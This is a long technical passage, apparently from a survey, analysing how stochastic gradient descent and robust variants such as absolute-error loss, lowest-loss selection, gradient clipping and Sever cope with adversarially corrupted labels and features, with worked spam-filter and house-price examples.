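The factor D is necessary. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of emails, half of them spam, and nothing else in those emails indicates which half. The best weight for the word is 0. The adversary labels all of these emails as spam, which changes 0.5% of all labels. SGD on the logistic loss then keeps raising the word's weight, because a larger weight always fits the corrupted labels better. At a large weight w, the excess risk is about 0.005w − 0.007, while the bound br is 0.005w. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the loss has slope 1 to the right of its minimum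 and the bias is −2. SGD that starts to the right of the minimum diverges to infinity at every step size.

No algorithm can improve much on bD in general. Suppose a 2ε share of inputs have x = 1 and the rest have x = 0, the weight w must lie between −D/2 and D/2, and the loss is the absolute error. The correct label at x = 1 is either D/2 or −D/2. By changing half of these labels, the adversary can make the two cases look identical, and any w then has an excess risk of at least εD in one of them. Here b = 2ε, so the upper bound bD is 2εD, twice the lower bound. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* proves a similar lower bound for gradients with finite variance and a stronger adversary, who can replace q of the T gradients instead of only changing labels. Every algorithm can then have an excess risk of order σR√(q/T), where R bounds the distance from the starting point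 to the optimum.

**Strongly convex loss.** The expression br − (μ/2)r² is largest at r = b/μ, so the excess risk is at most b²/(2μ). Strong convexity also implies F(ŵ) − F(w*) ≥ (μ/2)r², and combining the two inequalities gives r ≤ b/μ. Halving the corruption divides the bound on excess risk by four, compared with two in the convex case.

Ajalloeian and Stich prove the corresponding result for the last iterate of SGD with a constant step size α ≤ 1/L. If V bounds the expected squared length of the gradient noise, then in expectation

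F(w_T) − F(w*) ≤ (1 − αμ)^T (F(w₀) − F(w*)) + b²/(2μ) + αLV/(2μ).

Training for longer shrinks the first term and smaller steps shrink the third, but neither affects b²/(2μ). The same analysis also shows that SGD can reach the exact optimum despite bias if the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by a fixed factor. Some methods of compressing gradients meet this condition, but corrupted labels do not, because their bias remains at w*, where the true gradient is zero. This bias also doesn't fade with time, unlike the bias from a simulation that estimates the gradient with growing accuracy. In experiments in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), a bias that decayed like n^(−1/4) over n steps left the convergence rate unchanged, but the effect of a constant bias never disappeared.

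Fast convergence is therefore not evidence of robustness. In *On the Convergence of A Family of Robust Losses*, Han, Tsang and Chen (2016) prove that the error of SGD falls as 1/T under local strong convexity. They measure that error on the noisy-label training objective F̃, so the theorem shows that SGD quickly gets close to a minimum of F̃, but it does not bound the distance from that minimum to w*.

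**Non-convex loss.** Without convexity, a small step still lowers the risk on average if the gradient is larger than the bias. For an L-smooth F and α ≤ 1/L, Ajalloeian and Stich show that one step satisfies

E[F(w_{t+1})] ≤ F(w_t) − (α/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² + (α/2)b² + (α²L/2)V.

Summing over T steps and rearranging, the average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² is at most

2(F(w₀) − min F)/(αT) + b² + αLV.

So with small steps and enough of them, SGD finds weights at which the clean gradient is about b. No better guarantee is possible for SGD under a fixed bias vector, because it can stop only where the clean gradient cancels the bias. When noise dominates, reaching this floor takes on the order of V/b⁴ steps, or about 100 million if b = 0.01 and all other constants equal 1. Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks trained on corrupted labels, and note that more iterations do not improve its guarantee.

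### An example with regularised logistic regression

Suppose the spam filter uses a logistic loss with the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², inputs have norm at most 1, and ε = 0.01. The penalty does not involve the labels, so each flip still changes the gradient by yx, and b is at most 0.01. With μ = 0.1, corruption moves the weights by at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and raises the clean regularised risk by at most 0.01²/0.2 = 0.0005. With μ = 0.001, the two bounds are 10 and 0.05.

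The stronger penalty looks far better, but both bounds compare the corrupted filter with the best *penalised* filter, which may itself fit badly. To see how badly, suppose the data are as easy as possible, with a single feature that is 1 for every spam message and −1 for every legitimate one, and the adversary flips 1% of the marks.

| | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight without corruption | 1.63 | 5.25 |
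| Weight with corruption | 1.59 | 4.24 |
| Rise in clean regularised risk | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Logistic loss on clean data, without corruption | 0.178 | 0.005 |
| Logistic loss on clean data, with corruption | 0.185 | 0.014 |

The strongly penalised filter barely moves, but it gives an obvious spam message only an 84% probability of being spam, even without corruption. Its clean loss after the attack is thirteen times that of the weakly penalised filter. (Both filters still classify every message correctly.)

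The same trade-off holds in general. Let w° minimise the logistic loss without a penalty. Measured by that loss, the excess risk of the corrupted, penalised filter is at most

(μ/2)‖w°‖² + b²/(2μ).

The best choice is μ = b/‖w°‖, which gives b‖w°‖, the convex bound with ‖w°‖ in place of D. A penalty therefore substitutes for a limit on the size of the weights. To get the full benefit of the b²/(2μ) bound on the original loss, the curvature must come from the data.

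A penalty is most useful against attacks on rare features. In the earlier example of a word whose weight grew without limit, the penalty holds the weight at 1.63 when μ = 0.001 and at 0.05 when μ = 0.1. The penalty also affects experiments that compare methods. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) sets the regularisation parameter to 1 when it compares plain SGD with more robust methods on logistic regression with flipped labels. If the inputs have norms around 1, a penalty that strong keeps plain SGD's weights within about ε of their clean values, so there is little damage for another method to repair.

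### Limits of strong convexity

Strong convexity reduces the error from corruption but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a company estimates the share of spam in its mail by minimising ½(w − y)², which has μ = 1, over labels y that are 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. An adversary who changes 1% of the labels can make a true share of either 20% or 22% look like 21%. Any estimate from these labels is then off by at least one percentage point in one of the two cases. Plain SGD settles at 21%, so it is off by one point in both, which equals b/μ. No robust algorithm can therefore improve on plain SGD's worst case in this problem.

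In problems with many features, μ is usually small. In linear regression, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. The d eigenvalues add up to E[‖x‖²], so if inputs have norm at most 1, μ is at most 1/d. With 1,000 features, μ is at most 0.001, and the bound b/μ for ε = 1% and b = 0.01 is at least 10. The logistic loss has at most a quarter as much curvature. The Enron spam dataset that Diakonikolas and colleagues use has 5,116 features but only 4,137 training emails. With fewer emails than features, the training loss has directions with no curvature unless the learner adds a penalty.

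However, these bounds can be much too pessimistic about predictions. They combine the largest possible bias with the smallest curvature, although the adversary can usually add little bias in a direction where the inputs barely vary. In least-squares regression, the change in the fitted predictions is the least-squares fit to the label changes, so its mean square cannot exceed theirs. If the adversary shifts 1% of house prices by at most $100,000, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is at most $10,000, however strongly the features correlate. The weights may still change a lot, which matters to someone who wants to know the effect of floor area on price.

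### The order of the examples

So far SGD has drawn its examples at random. If it makes a single pass through data in the order they arrive, the adversary may also choose when the corrupted examples appear. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, approximate the effect on the final weights of removing an example used at step s by

α_s (I − α_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − α_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(w_s; x, y),

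where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step k. Each later step multiplies the effect by another factor. In a μ-strongly convex problem with a constant, sufficiently small step size, that factor is at most 1 − αμ, so old corruption fades.

Take the regularised spam filter with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, and a stream of 1,000 emails, ten of them with flipped labels. If the ten come last, they can move the final weights by up to

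(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 0.96,

nearly ten times the bound b/μ = 0.1 for random order. If they come first, the 990 clean emails that follow reduce their effect to less than 0.0001.

Decreasing step sizes can reverse this. With α_t = c/t, the update at step s is scaled by c/s, and curvature μ then multiplies its effect by about (s/T)^(cμ). The example used at step s therefore has a total weight proportional to s^(cμ−1). All examples count equally if cμ = 1, and earlier ones count more if cμ is smaller.

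Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found both patterns in experiments on regularised logistic regression. They used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, one of them a spam dataset, and an adversary who could alter inputs within fixed limits. When the goal was to damage the final classifier, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the step size was constant or fell as 1/√t, and on the start if it fell as 1/t. Their 1/t schedule used cμ = 0.1 or 0.2, counting only the penalty's curvature. At 0.1, the formula gives the first example about 220 times the weight of the last. Flipping labels at the start, at the end or at random did less damage than their best attack.

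Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that averaging the second half of the iterates would make learners less vulnerable, but they did not test this. For label flips with a constant step size, a calculation supports the conjecture. Each flipped label initially moves the weights by at most α, and each later step multiplies this effect by at most 1 − αμ, so the effect summed over all later iterates is at most 1/μ. The average contains T/2 iterates, so q flipped labels move it by at most 2q/(μT), or 2ε/μ, wherever the adversary puts them. In the spam example this bound is 0.2, compared with 0.96 for the last iterate. Shuffling stored data before training also removes the adversary's control over the order.

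Neural networks only partly follow the strongly convex pattern. In a language model with 410 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that examples had a large influence very briefly at the start of training, then little for a long stretch, and gradually more towards the end. Damping by curvature would predict the late rise but not the early peak.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The bound b²/(2μ) doesn't actually require strong convexity. It follows from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which asks that for all w

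‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − min F).

Under the PL condition, the gradient can be small only where the risk is close to its minimum. If training ends at a point where the clean gradient has norm at most b, rearranging the condition gives an excess risk of at most b²/(2μ). Ajalloeian and Stich's finite-step theorem for strongly convex losses also holds without strong convexity, because it assumes only smoothness and the PL condition.

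Every differentiable μ-strongly convex function on the whole space satisfies the PL condition with the same μ, but so do many functions with more than one minimiser. For example, if "wire" and "transfer" always occur together, the linear regression loss is not strongly convex. It still satisfies the PL condition, with μ equal to the smallest *non-zero* eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], so corruption has a bounded effect on the predictions. If the words almost always occur together, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is tiny and the bound is again weak.

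The PL condition also allows some non-convex functions. For example, w² + 3sin²w curves downwards in places, but its gradient is zero only at the minimum, w = 0. A loss that satisfies the condition everywhere cannot have a zero gradient at any point above its minimum. The earlier example of a risk on which SGD can get stuck has a zero gradient well above its minimum, so it fails the condition for every μ > 0. The logistic loss without a penalty also fails the condition, at least when the data contain both labels for the same inputs, because its slope stays bounded while the excess risk grows without limit.

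## SGD variants that limit the influence of each example

Under the squared loss, a single wrong label can move the weights any distance. To prevent this, a learner can change the loss, skip examples that fit badly, or clip large gradients. All three methods reduce the influence of labels far from the current prediction. This can remove the effect of corruption or only limit it, depending on what the adversary sees and, for some methods, on where training starts.

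### SGD on the absolute error

The absolute error |y − w·x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so SGD uses only the sign of the residual y − w·x:

w_{t+1} = w_t + α_t sign(y − w_t·x) x.

A house price mistyped as $1 billion now moves the weights no further than one that is a dollar too high. The step length is still proportional to the length of the input x, which helps an adversary who can forge inputs. Pesme and Flammarion analyse this method with step sizes proportional to 1/√t and the average of all iterates as its output. They assume Gaussian inputs with mean zero and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_noise in every label. An oblivious adversary also adds an error of any size to each label with probability ε.

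The weights converge to w* for any ε below 1. At w*, the residual consists only of noise and corruption, both independent of x. The average update is therefore proportional to E[sign(residual)] · E[x], which is zero because E[x] = 0. This holds even if every corrupted label is too high.

The argument fails for inputs whose mean is not zero. A model of house prices usually has a constant term, whose input is always 1, and corruption shifts that term. Suppose the adversary adds $1 million to 10% of the prices. SGD then raises the constant until half of all labels lie below the prediction, which puts about 56% of the clean labels below it. With σ_noise = $40,000, the shift is about $5,600, almost exactly the lower bound on the error in estimating a single average. The coefficient on floor area still converges to the right value if the learner measures floor area relative to its mean.

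Corruption does slow learning down. Pesme and Flammarion show that the gradient of the expected absolute error is a positive number times H(w − w*), where H = E[xxᵀ]. It therefore has the same direction as the gradient of the squared loss on clean data, and corruption affects only its length. At w* the matrix of second derivatives is

√(2/π) · (1 − ε̃)/σ_noise · H,

where ε̃ is an effective corruption fraction that counts small errors less than large ones. An error as large as σ_noise counts as 0.39 of a corrupted label, and one of 3σ_noise as 0.99.

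Far from w*, the expected absolute error is almost linear, so it is not strongly convex. Near w* it is, and this is enough for a fast rate. After n examples, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the averaged weights and those of w* is of order

σ_noise²d/((1 − ε̃)²n),

plus terms for the starting point and step size that also shrink at least as fast as 1/n, up to logarithms. General convex problems allow only 1/√n. None of the terms of order 1/n depends on the smallest eigenvalue of H, so correlated inputs do little harm, and the learner needs to know neither ε nor σ_noise. At ε̃ = 90%, the displayed term requires 100 times as many examples as clean data would. A trivial lower bound requires ten times as many, and Pesme and Flammarion leave open which is right.

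In their experiments on synthetic data with more than half the labels corrupted, the method almost matched least squares fitted to only the clean examples. SGD on the squared loss was not competitive. They also tried the Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold and linear beyond it. With the best threshold, it did as well as their method, but a threshold five times larger left a larger error, and one five times smaller slowed convergence.

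**An adversary who sees the inputs.** Suppose the corrupted positions are still random, but the adversary can look at each house before setting its false price. It makes large houses look far too expensive and small ones far too cheap. With one Gaussian input of mean zero and variance 1, every corrupted label now pushes the weight upwards, by α_t|x|. Setting the average update to zero shows that SGD settles at

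w − w* = σ_noise · t/√(1 − t²), where t = ε/(1 − ε).

More data does not reduce the error, which is 0.01σ_noise at ε = 1%, 0.11σ_noise at 10% and 0.89σ_noise at 40%, and grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

The error of the estimator by Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, described earlier, vanishes, though very slowly, when the adversary sees the inputs but cannot choose which examples to corrupt. Pesme and Flammarion's statement that convergence to the true weights is possible only against an oblivious adversary is therefore too strong.

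### Exact recovery when clean labels have no noise

The error in the last formula is proportional to σ_noise, so it is zero if the clean labels are exact. Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that in that case SGD on the absolute error recovers w* for any ε below one half. With probability ε, the adversary may corrupt a given label, and it may choose the false value knowing both the input and w*.

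To see why, let the inputs have length 1 and let r be the current distance from w*. The sign of a clean residual always moves the weights in a useful direction, and at worst every corrupted one moves them in the opposite direction. One step with step size α therefore changes the expected squared distance from r² to at most

r² − 2α(1 − 2ε) E|(w* − w)·x| + α².

For inputs spread evenly over all d directions, E|(w* − w)·x| is about 0.8r/√d. The best step size is then about 0.8(1 − 2ε)r/√d, and it multiplies the squared distance by about

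1 − 0.64(1 − 2ε)²/d.

With d = 100, halving the distance takes about 220 examples on clean data and 5,400 at ε = 40%.

The learner does not know r, but if r shrinks by a constant factor per step, the step size should as well. Jeong and colleagues therefore use α_t = α₀ρ^t with ρ slightly below 1. Their theorem bounds the error after T steps by a quantity of order

exp(−CT(1 − 2ε)²/(d log²T)),

up to factors that grow slowly by comparison, where C is a constant. The learner must choose ρ using ε, d and T, and α₀ using a bound on the length of w*. If the steps shrink too quickly, the weights stop moving before they reach w*. In experiments with d = 100 and labels whose signs the adversary flipped, ρ = 1/1.00005 worked up to ε = 45%. The slower decay ρ = 1/1.00001 worked up to 47.5%.

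No method can tolerate this adversary corrupting more than half of the labels, because flipping the sign of most labels makes the data indistinguishable from data generated by −w* with a minority of labels flipped. If the corruption is oblivious and equally likely to be positive or negative, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes 1 − ε, and the method works for any ε below 1.

Jeong and colleagues contrast their exponential rate with Pesme and Flammarion's √(d/n), but the two rates are for different problems. When every clean label contains Gaussian noise, no method can beat √(d/n), even without an adversary. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that slower decay may be better under such noise. Their method still did well on a dataset of 1,599 wines with human quality ratings, after they added large errors to 20% of the ratings. Its mean squared error on the original ratings was 0.463, compared with 0.422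 for ordinary regression trained on the original ratings and more than 32 for ordinary regression trained on the corrupted ones.

Both theorems assume that the adversary cannot choose which labels to corrupt. According to Jeong and colleagues, it is an open question how much corruption a streaming method can tolerate without that assumption.

### Stepping on the example with the lowest loss

Another option is to keep the loss function unchanged and avoid examples that look corrupted. The method in *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (Shah, Wu and Sanghavi, 2020) draws k examples at each step, computes the loss of each, and updates the weights using only the one with the lowest loss. When k = 1, this is plain SGD.

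If the current weights fit the clean data, corrupted examples have the highest losses, and SGD uses one only when all k draws are corrupted, which has probability ε^k. If the weights fit the corrupted data instead, SGD uses a corrupted example whenever at least one of the k draws is corrupted, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For example, suppose a learner estimates a single price under the squared loss. Every genuine label is $300,000, but the adversary has changed 20% of the labels to $400,000. The genuine labels have a lower loss than the false ones if the estimate is below $350,000 and a higher loss if it is above.

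| Examples drawn, k | Steps on false labels when the estimate is below $350,000 | Steps on false labels when it is above $350,000 | Estimate that SGD settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $320,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | $304,000 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% | $300,800 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 59.0% | $300,160 or $359,040 |

Up to k = 3, a larger draw gives a better estimate. With k = 4, a second resting point appears at $359,040, a much worse estimate than plain SGD gives. A learner that starts at $400,000 gets stuck there.

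In general, selecting by loss amounts to minimising a different objective, which can have bad local minima even though every individual loss is convex. For a single weight, Shah and colleagues show that training avoids them from any starting point if

1 − (1 − ε)^k < 1/(1 + κ^(3/2)),

where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures of the individual losses. With k = 2, this allows ε up to 29% if all losses have the same curvature, but only 5.7% for κ = 4 and 1.5% for κ = 10. With several weights, their condition also becomes stricter when some outliers are much further from w* than others, so they suggest filtering out extreme points first.

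The guarantee is much better near w*. If the clean labels are exact, Shah and colleagues bound the distance from w* by ε^kG/m, where G bounds the gradients of the corrupted examples and m measures the curvature of the new objective. The corresponding bound for plain SGD has ε in place of ε^k. However, m also falls as k rises, so the gain is smaller than the change from ε to ε^k suggests. Clean examples with high losses are rarely selected, so SGD learns little from them. Shah and colleagues give no worst-case guarantee for noisy clean labels. In that case, an adversary can make errors smaller than the noise, which selection by loss cannot detect.

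They also tested the idea on neural networks, with a version that keeps the 60% of each batch with the lowest losses. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). All corrupted examples of a class received the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Corrupted share | MNIST: plain SGD | MNIST: lowest losses | MNIST: clean examples only | CIFAR-10: plain SGD | CIFAR-10: lowest losses | CIFAR-10: clean examples only |
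|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| 20% | 92.5 | 95.8 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 77.8 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 85.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 84.4 |

On MNIST, selection removed most of the damage at high corruption but did slightly worse than plain SGD at 10% corruption. On CIFAR-10, it recovered about half the lost accuracy at 10% and 20% corruption but hardly any at 40%, even though it would have removed almost every corrupted example at that level if those examples had had the highest losses. Networks can learn to fit wrong labels during training, after which the mislabeled examples no longer have high losses.

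**Hard thresholding.** Selecting by loss has an older counterpart in regression, which Bhatia, Jain and Kar introduced in 2015. It treats the label errors δ₁, …, δ_n as unknowns and looks for the weights and errors that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − δᵢ)², with at most εn of the δᵢ different from zero.

Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, as Pesme and Flammarion note, but it is easy to solve for either the weights or the errors δᵢ when the other is fixed. With the weights fixed, the best δᵢ cancel the εn largest residuals and are zero elsewhere, which is the thresholding step. With the errors fixed, least squares gives the best weights. The simplest algorithm alternates between these two steps, so each round drops the εn worst-fitting examples and refits.

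In the example with one price, this algorithm recovers even from a start at $400,000. It first drops 20% of the data, all of it genuine. The average of the rest is $325,000, so the false labels now fit worst. The next round drops them and returns exactly $300,000. The algorithm can get stuck in this example only if ε exceeds one third. It does better than the lowest-loss rule with k = 4 because it discards a fixed share of the data, while that rule uses only the best-fitting example of each draw. The batch version that Shah and colleagues tested is closer to hard thresholding in this respect.

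Against an oblivious adversary, a 2017 refinement by Bhatia, Jain and colleagues converges to the true weights at rate σ_noise√(d/n)/(1 − ε), essentially the same rate as SGD on the absolute error. But these methods process the whole dataset in every round, and they slow down when inputs are strongly correlated. In Pesme and Flammarion's experiments with more than half the labels corrupted, neither the 2015 method nor the 2017 one was competitive. A later variant with an adaptive threshold was about as accurate as SGD on the absolute error but took longer to reach that accuracy.

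### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping is the most widely applicable of these methods, because it does not depend on the form of the loss. It shortens any gradient longer than a chosen level λ and keeps its direction:

clip(g, λ) = g · min{1, λ/‖g‖}.

In linear regression, SGD that clips the gradient of the squared loss to length at most λ is equivalent to SGD on a Huber loss with threshold λ/‖x‖. The gradient has length |w·x − y|·‖x‖, so clipping leaves residuals up to λ/‖x‖ unchanged and reduces larger ones to that size. If λ is very small, SGD uses only the sign of nearly every residual, as with the absolute error, but these steps all have the same length, however large x is.

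**Choosing the level.** A low level limits the adversary but also distorts genuine gradients. Let σ² bound the expected squared length of the noise in a clean gradient. If λ is at least twice the length of the true gradient ∇F(w), clipping shifts the average of the clean gradients by at most 2σ²/λ, as *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* shows. An adversary who replaces an ε share of the gradients can shift the average of the clipped ones by at most 2ελ. The total bias therefore satisfies

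b ≤ 2σ²/λ + 2ελ.

The best clipping level is λ = σ/√ε, which gives a bias of b ≤ 4σ√ε. At ε = 1% the level is 10σ, so clipping leaves most genuine gradients unchanged. Substituting this bias into the bounds for plain SGD shows that, after long enough training, the excess risk is at most 4σD√ε for convex losses and 8σ²ε/μ for strongly convex ones.

**A guarantee for the final weights.** The convex bound in the last paragraph applies to the average of the iterates, in expectation. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* instead bounds the risk of the final weights with high probability. The step size falls linearly from α at the first step to α/T at the last. The risk F must be convex and L-smooth, and the starting point must lie within a known distance R of w*. The adversary can inspect each gradient before deciding whether to replace it, but cannot see future examples.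 It can replace at most q gradients, and the learner must know q to set the clipping level and the step size. With probability at least 1 − p,

F(w_{T+1}) − F(w*) ≤ 1024LR²(ℓ + q)/T + 256σR√((ℓ + q)/T), where ℓ = log(8/p).

(The theorem also covers noise with infinite variance, for which the square root becomes a smaller power.) If the adversary can replace an ε share of the gradients, then q = εT, and as T grows the bound tends to

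1024LR²ε + 256σR√ε.

For small ε the second term dominates, so the floor is of order σR√ε. This matches the paper's lower bound of order σR√(q/T), given earlier, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

However, the upper bound has little numerical value. By smoothness, the starting point already has an excess risk of at most LR²/2, and the first term of the bound alone exceeds this when ε is above 1/2048, or about 0.05%. At ε = 1%, the theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker than the one a learner has without training. The theorem's contribution is to establish the order of the error and show that the last iterate achieves it. Linear decay also makes the final steps too short for the previously described attack on the end of the stream to work.

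**The dimension hidden in σ.** In this theorem, σ² bounds the expected squared length of the whole noise vector. In most of the results above, it bounds the variance in each direction separately. If the variance is σ² in each of d directions, the squared length of the noise averages dσ², and the floor becomes

σR√(dε).

For a model with 1,000 weights, this is about 32 times σR√ε. The lower bound comes from a one-dimensional example, so it does not show whether the factor is necessary.

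With clipping by length, the error does depend to some extent on d. The noise in a typical uncorrupted gradient has length about σ√d, so a clipping level below that would shorten nearly all uncorrupted gradients. A higher level lets the adversary send gradients of length σ√d that all point the same way, which shifts the average by about εσ√d.

An adversary who changes only labels can't make the bias of clipped SGD grow with the dimension d in a linear model, at least when the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. A relabelled example's gradient is still parallel to its input x, so after clipping to norm λ its component in any fixed direction v is at most λ|v·x|/‖x‖, which is typically about λ/√d. The adversary can increase this by only a factor of order √log(1/ε) by choosing the examples with the largest |v·x|. With λ = σ√(d/ε), the total bias is then of order σ√(ε log(1/ε)).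 Dimension is therefore a serious problem mainly when the adversary can also forge inputs.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, study clipped SGD on strongly convex problems in which the best weights w*_t may drift over time. They bound the regret, the sum of the distances ‖w_t − w*_t‖ over all T steps. As in the theorem for the final weights, the adversary sees each example before deciding whether to corrupt it. The learner must know a bound on the clean gradients, but not the noise level or the number of corrupted examples q.

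Without drift, and with step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the regret is at most of order T^(5/6) + qT^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The average distance from the best weights is therefore at most of order T^(−1/6) + q/T^(1/4), a bound that tends to zero only if q grows more slowly than T^(1/4). For a stream of 100 million examples, T^(1/4) is 100, or one example in a million. If the gradients are sub-Gaussian and the learner is given a bound on their noise, q can grow almost as fast as T^(2/3), which is about 215,000 examples, or 0.2% of the same stream. Neither theorem gives a useful bound when a constant fraction of a long stream is corrupted.

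No algorithm could make the average distance vanish in that case. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy prove that an adversary who chooses when to corrupt examples can force a regret of order qD, even without drift. For instance, it could corrupt the first q examples, leaving the learner with no information during that time. With q = εT, the average distance is then at least of order εD. A large gap remains between this lower bound and their upper bound.

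Their main practical finding is that, in simulations with 10,000 steps, the best step sizes fell more slowly the more drift or corruption the stream contained. Steps that fall as 1/t are best for a fixed target, but they count old and new data equally, so the weights cannot follow a moving target. Larger steps make each corrupted example more harmful at first, but they also let later clean examples undo the damage sooner.

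### When ordinary training is enough

When only the labels are corrupted, a loss with bounded slope often makes further defences unnecessary. The prediction-error bound given earlier from *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems* (Chinot, 2019) applies to minimising the training loss without filtering or clipping. It covers the Huber loss, with or without a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalised kernel methods, which fit non-linear functions.

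The proof idea is short enough to sketch for a very large sample. Let r be the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of the trained model and those of the best one. The theorem assumes what is called a local Bernstein condition, under which a model that differs from the best one by r has an excess risk of at least r²/A. This is a form of strong convexity that concerns predictions instead of weights, and it has to hold only near the best model. If the loss has slope at most G, relabelling an example changes the comparison between two models by at most 2G times the difference between their predictions. When the corrupted positions are independent of the inputs, that difference averages at most r, so corruption of an ε share changes the comparison by at most 2Gεr. The trained model does at least as well as the best one on the corrupted labels, so r²/A ≤ 2Gεr, and hence

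r ≤ 2AGε.

With the absolute error and Gaussian noise, G is 1 and A is about 2.5σ_noise when r is small. For house prices with σ_noise = $40,000 and ε = 1%, r is therefore at most about $2,000, compared with a floor of $500 for estimating a single average. If the adversary chooses which houses to relabel, Cauchy–Schwarz gives √ε in place of ε, and the bound rises to about $20,000. In this worst case, the two models differ mainly on a few houses, and the adversary relabels exactly those.

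**Training on several machines.** In distributed training, each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and a central server normally averages the gradients. If some workers may send arbitrary messages, the server needs a robust aggregator, such as the median of each coordinate, because a single enormous gradient can ruin an average. Earlier work applied the same aggregators to label poisoning, where workers compute their gradients correctly but from data with wrong labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), by Peng, Li and Ling, reports that plain averaging is more robust than these aggregators against such attacks when the workers hold different kinds of data.

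For example, suppose ten offices with equal amounts of mail train a shared spam filter with the logistic loss. The word "invoice" occurs in only three of them, always in legitimate mail, and nothing else in those emails shows whether they are spam. The gradient for this word is zero in the other seven offices, so the median is zero too, and the filter learns nothing about "invoice" even if all labels are correct. With averaging, by contrast, the filter classifies invoices correctly even if one of the three offices flips all its labels. Two thirds of the labels on invoices are still right, so the filter gives an invoice a one-in-three probability of being spam.

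The median treats the three offices as outliers because their data are unusual, although most of their labels are right. Averaging avoids this mistake, and it is safe here because a flipped label changes a gradient by a limited amount. The change can be unlimited if an office can send the server any gradient or add arbitrarily large inputs to its data.

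## Corrupted features and robust estimation of the gradient

Suppose 99 of 100 training points satisfy y = x, with x equal to 1 or −1, and an adversary controls the last point. If the adversary can change only the label and sets it to −100, regression on the absolute error still returns slope 1, because the 99 clean points outvote the corrupted one. If the adversary can also change the input and turns the point into (100, −100), the total loss becomes

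99|w − 1| + 100|w + 1|,

which is smallest at w = −1. The model now predicts the wrong sign for every clean point.

A *leverage point* is an example whose extreme input gives it a large effect on the fitted model. The absolute error limits the slope of the loss to 1, but the gradient is that slope times x, so the forged point's gradient is 100 times as large as a clean point's. Dropping the examples with the highest losses does not reliably help either, because at w = −1 the forged point has zero loss while every clean point has a loss of 2. In experiments by Diakonikolas and colleagues, coordinated forgeries also often had lower losses than the real data.

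Clipping every gradient to length 1 would solve this example, since the forged point would then carry no more weight than each of the other 99. With many weights, though, clipping does not stop forged gradients of ordinary length that all point the same way. To detect them, the learner has to examine many gradients together along each direction.

### Finding corrupted gradients by their variance

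Suppose we have 1,000 gradients for a model with a single weight. The clean ones have mean 0 and variance 1, and the adversary replaces ten of them. Placing the ten at +20 shifts the mean by 0.2 but raises the variance to about 5, so a learner who knows that clean gradients have variance 1 can detect the corruption. Placing them at +3 raises the variance to only 1.08, so they go undetected, but they shift the mean by only 0.03.

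More generally, an ε share of gradients at distance a from the clean mean shifts the mean by εa and adds about εa² to the variance. If clean gradients have variance 1 and the learner intervenes whenever the variance exceeds 2, the adversary can shift the mean most without triggering an intervention by setting a to about 1/√ε. For ε = 1%, the corrupted gradients are then 10 above the clean mean and shift the mean by 0.1. When clean gradients have variance σ², the largest undetected shift is of order σ√ε.

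With many weights, the learner also has to find the direction in which the forgeries point. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, clean gradients have variance 1 in every direction, and 1,000 of 100,000 gradients are forgeries. A clean gradient has length about √1000, or 32. The adversary gives its forgeries the same length and points them all in one direction v. They shift the mean by 0.32, and no rule based on length can separate them from the clean gradients. But the variance along v is about 11, compared with at most about 1.2 in directions perpendicular to v. The direction of greatest variance is therefore almost exactly v, and standard linear algebra routines can compute it. Along that direction, the forgeries have a component of about 32, while those of clean gradients are mostly between −2 and 2.

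The method that Diakonikolas and colleagues call Sever applies this test to a trained model:

1. Train on the current data until the learner reaches an approximate stationary point w of the training loss.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at w, and subtract the average gradient from each.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
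5. If the average score is below a fixed multiple of σ², return w. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, delete all examples that score at least that much, and go back to step 1.

The random threshold makes the probability of deleting an example proportional to its score. If ten forged gradients are at +20, each scores 392, and clean gradients score about 1 on average. One round therefore deletes all ten forged gradients and, on average, fewer than three clean ones.

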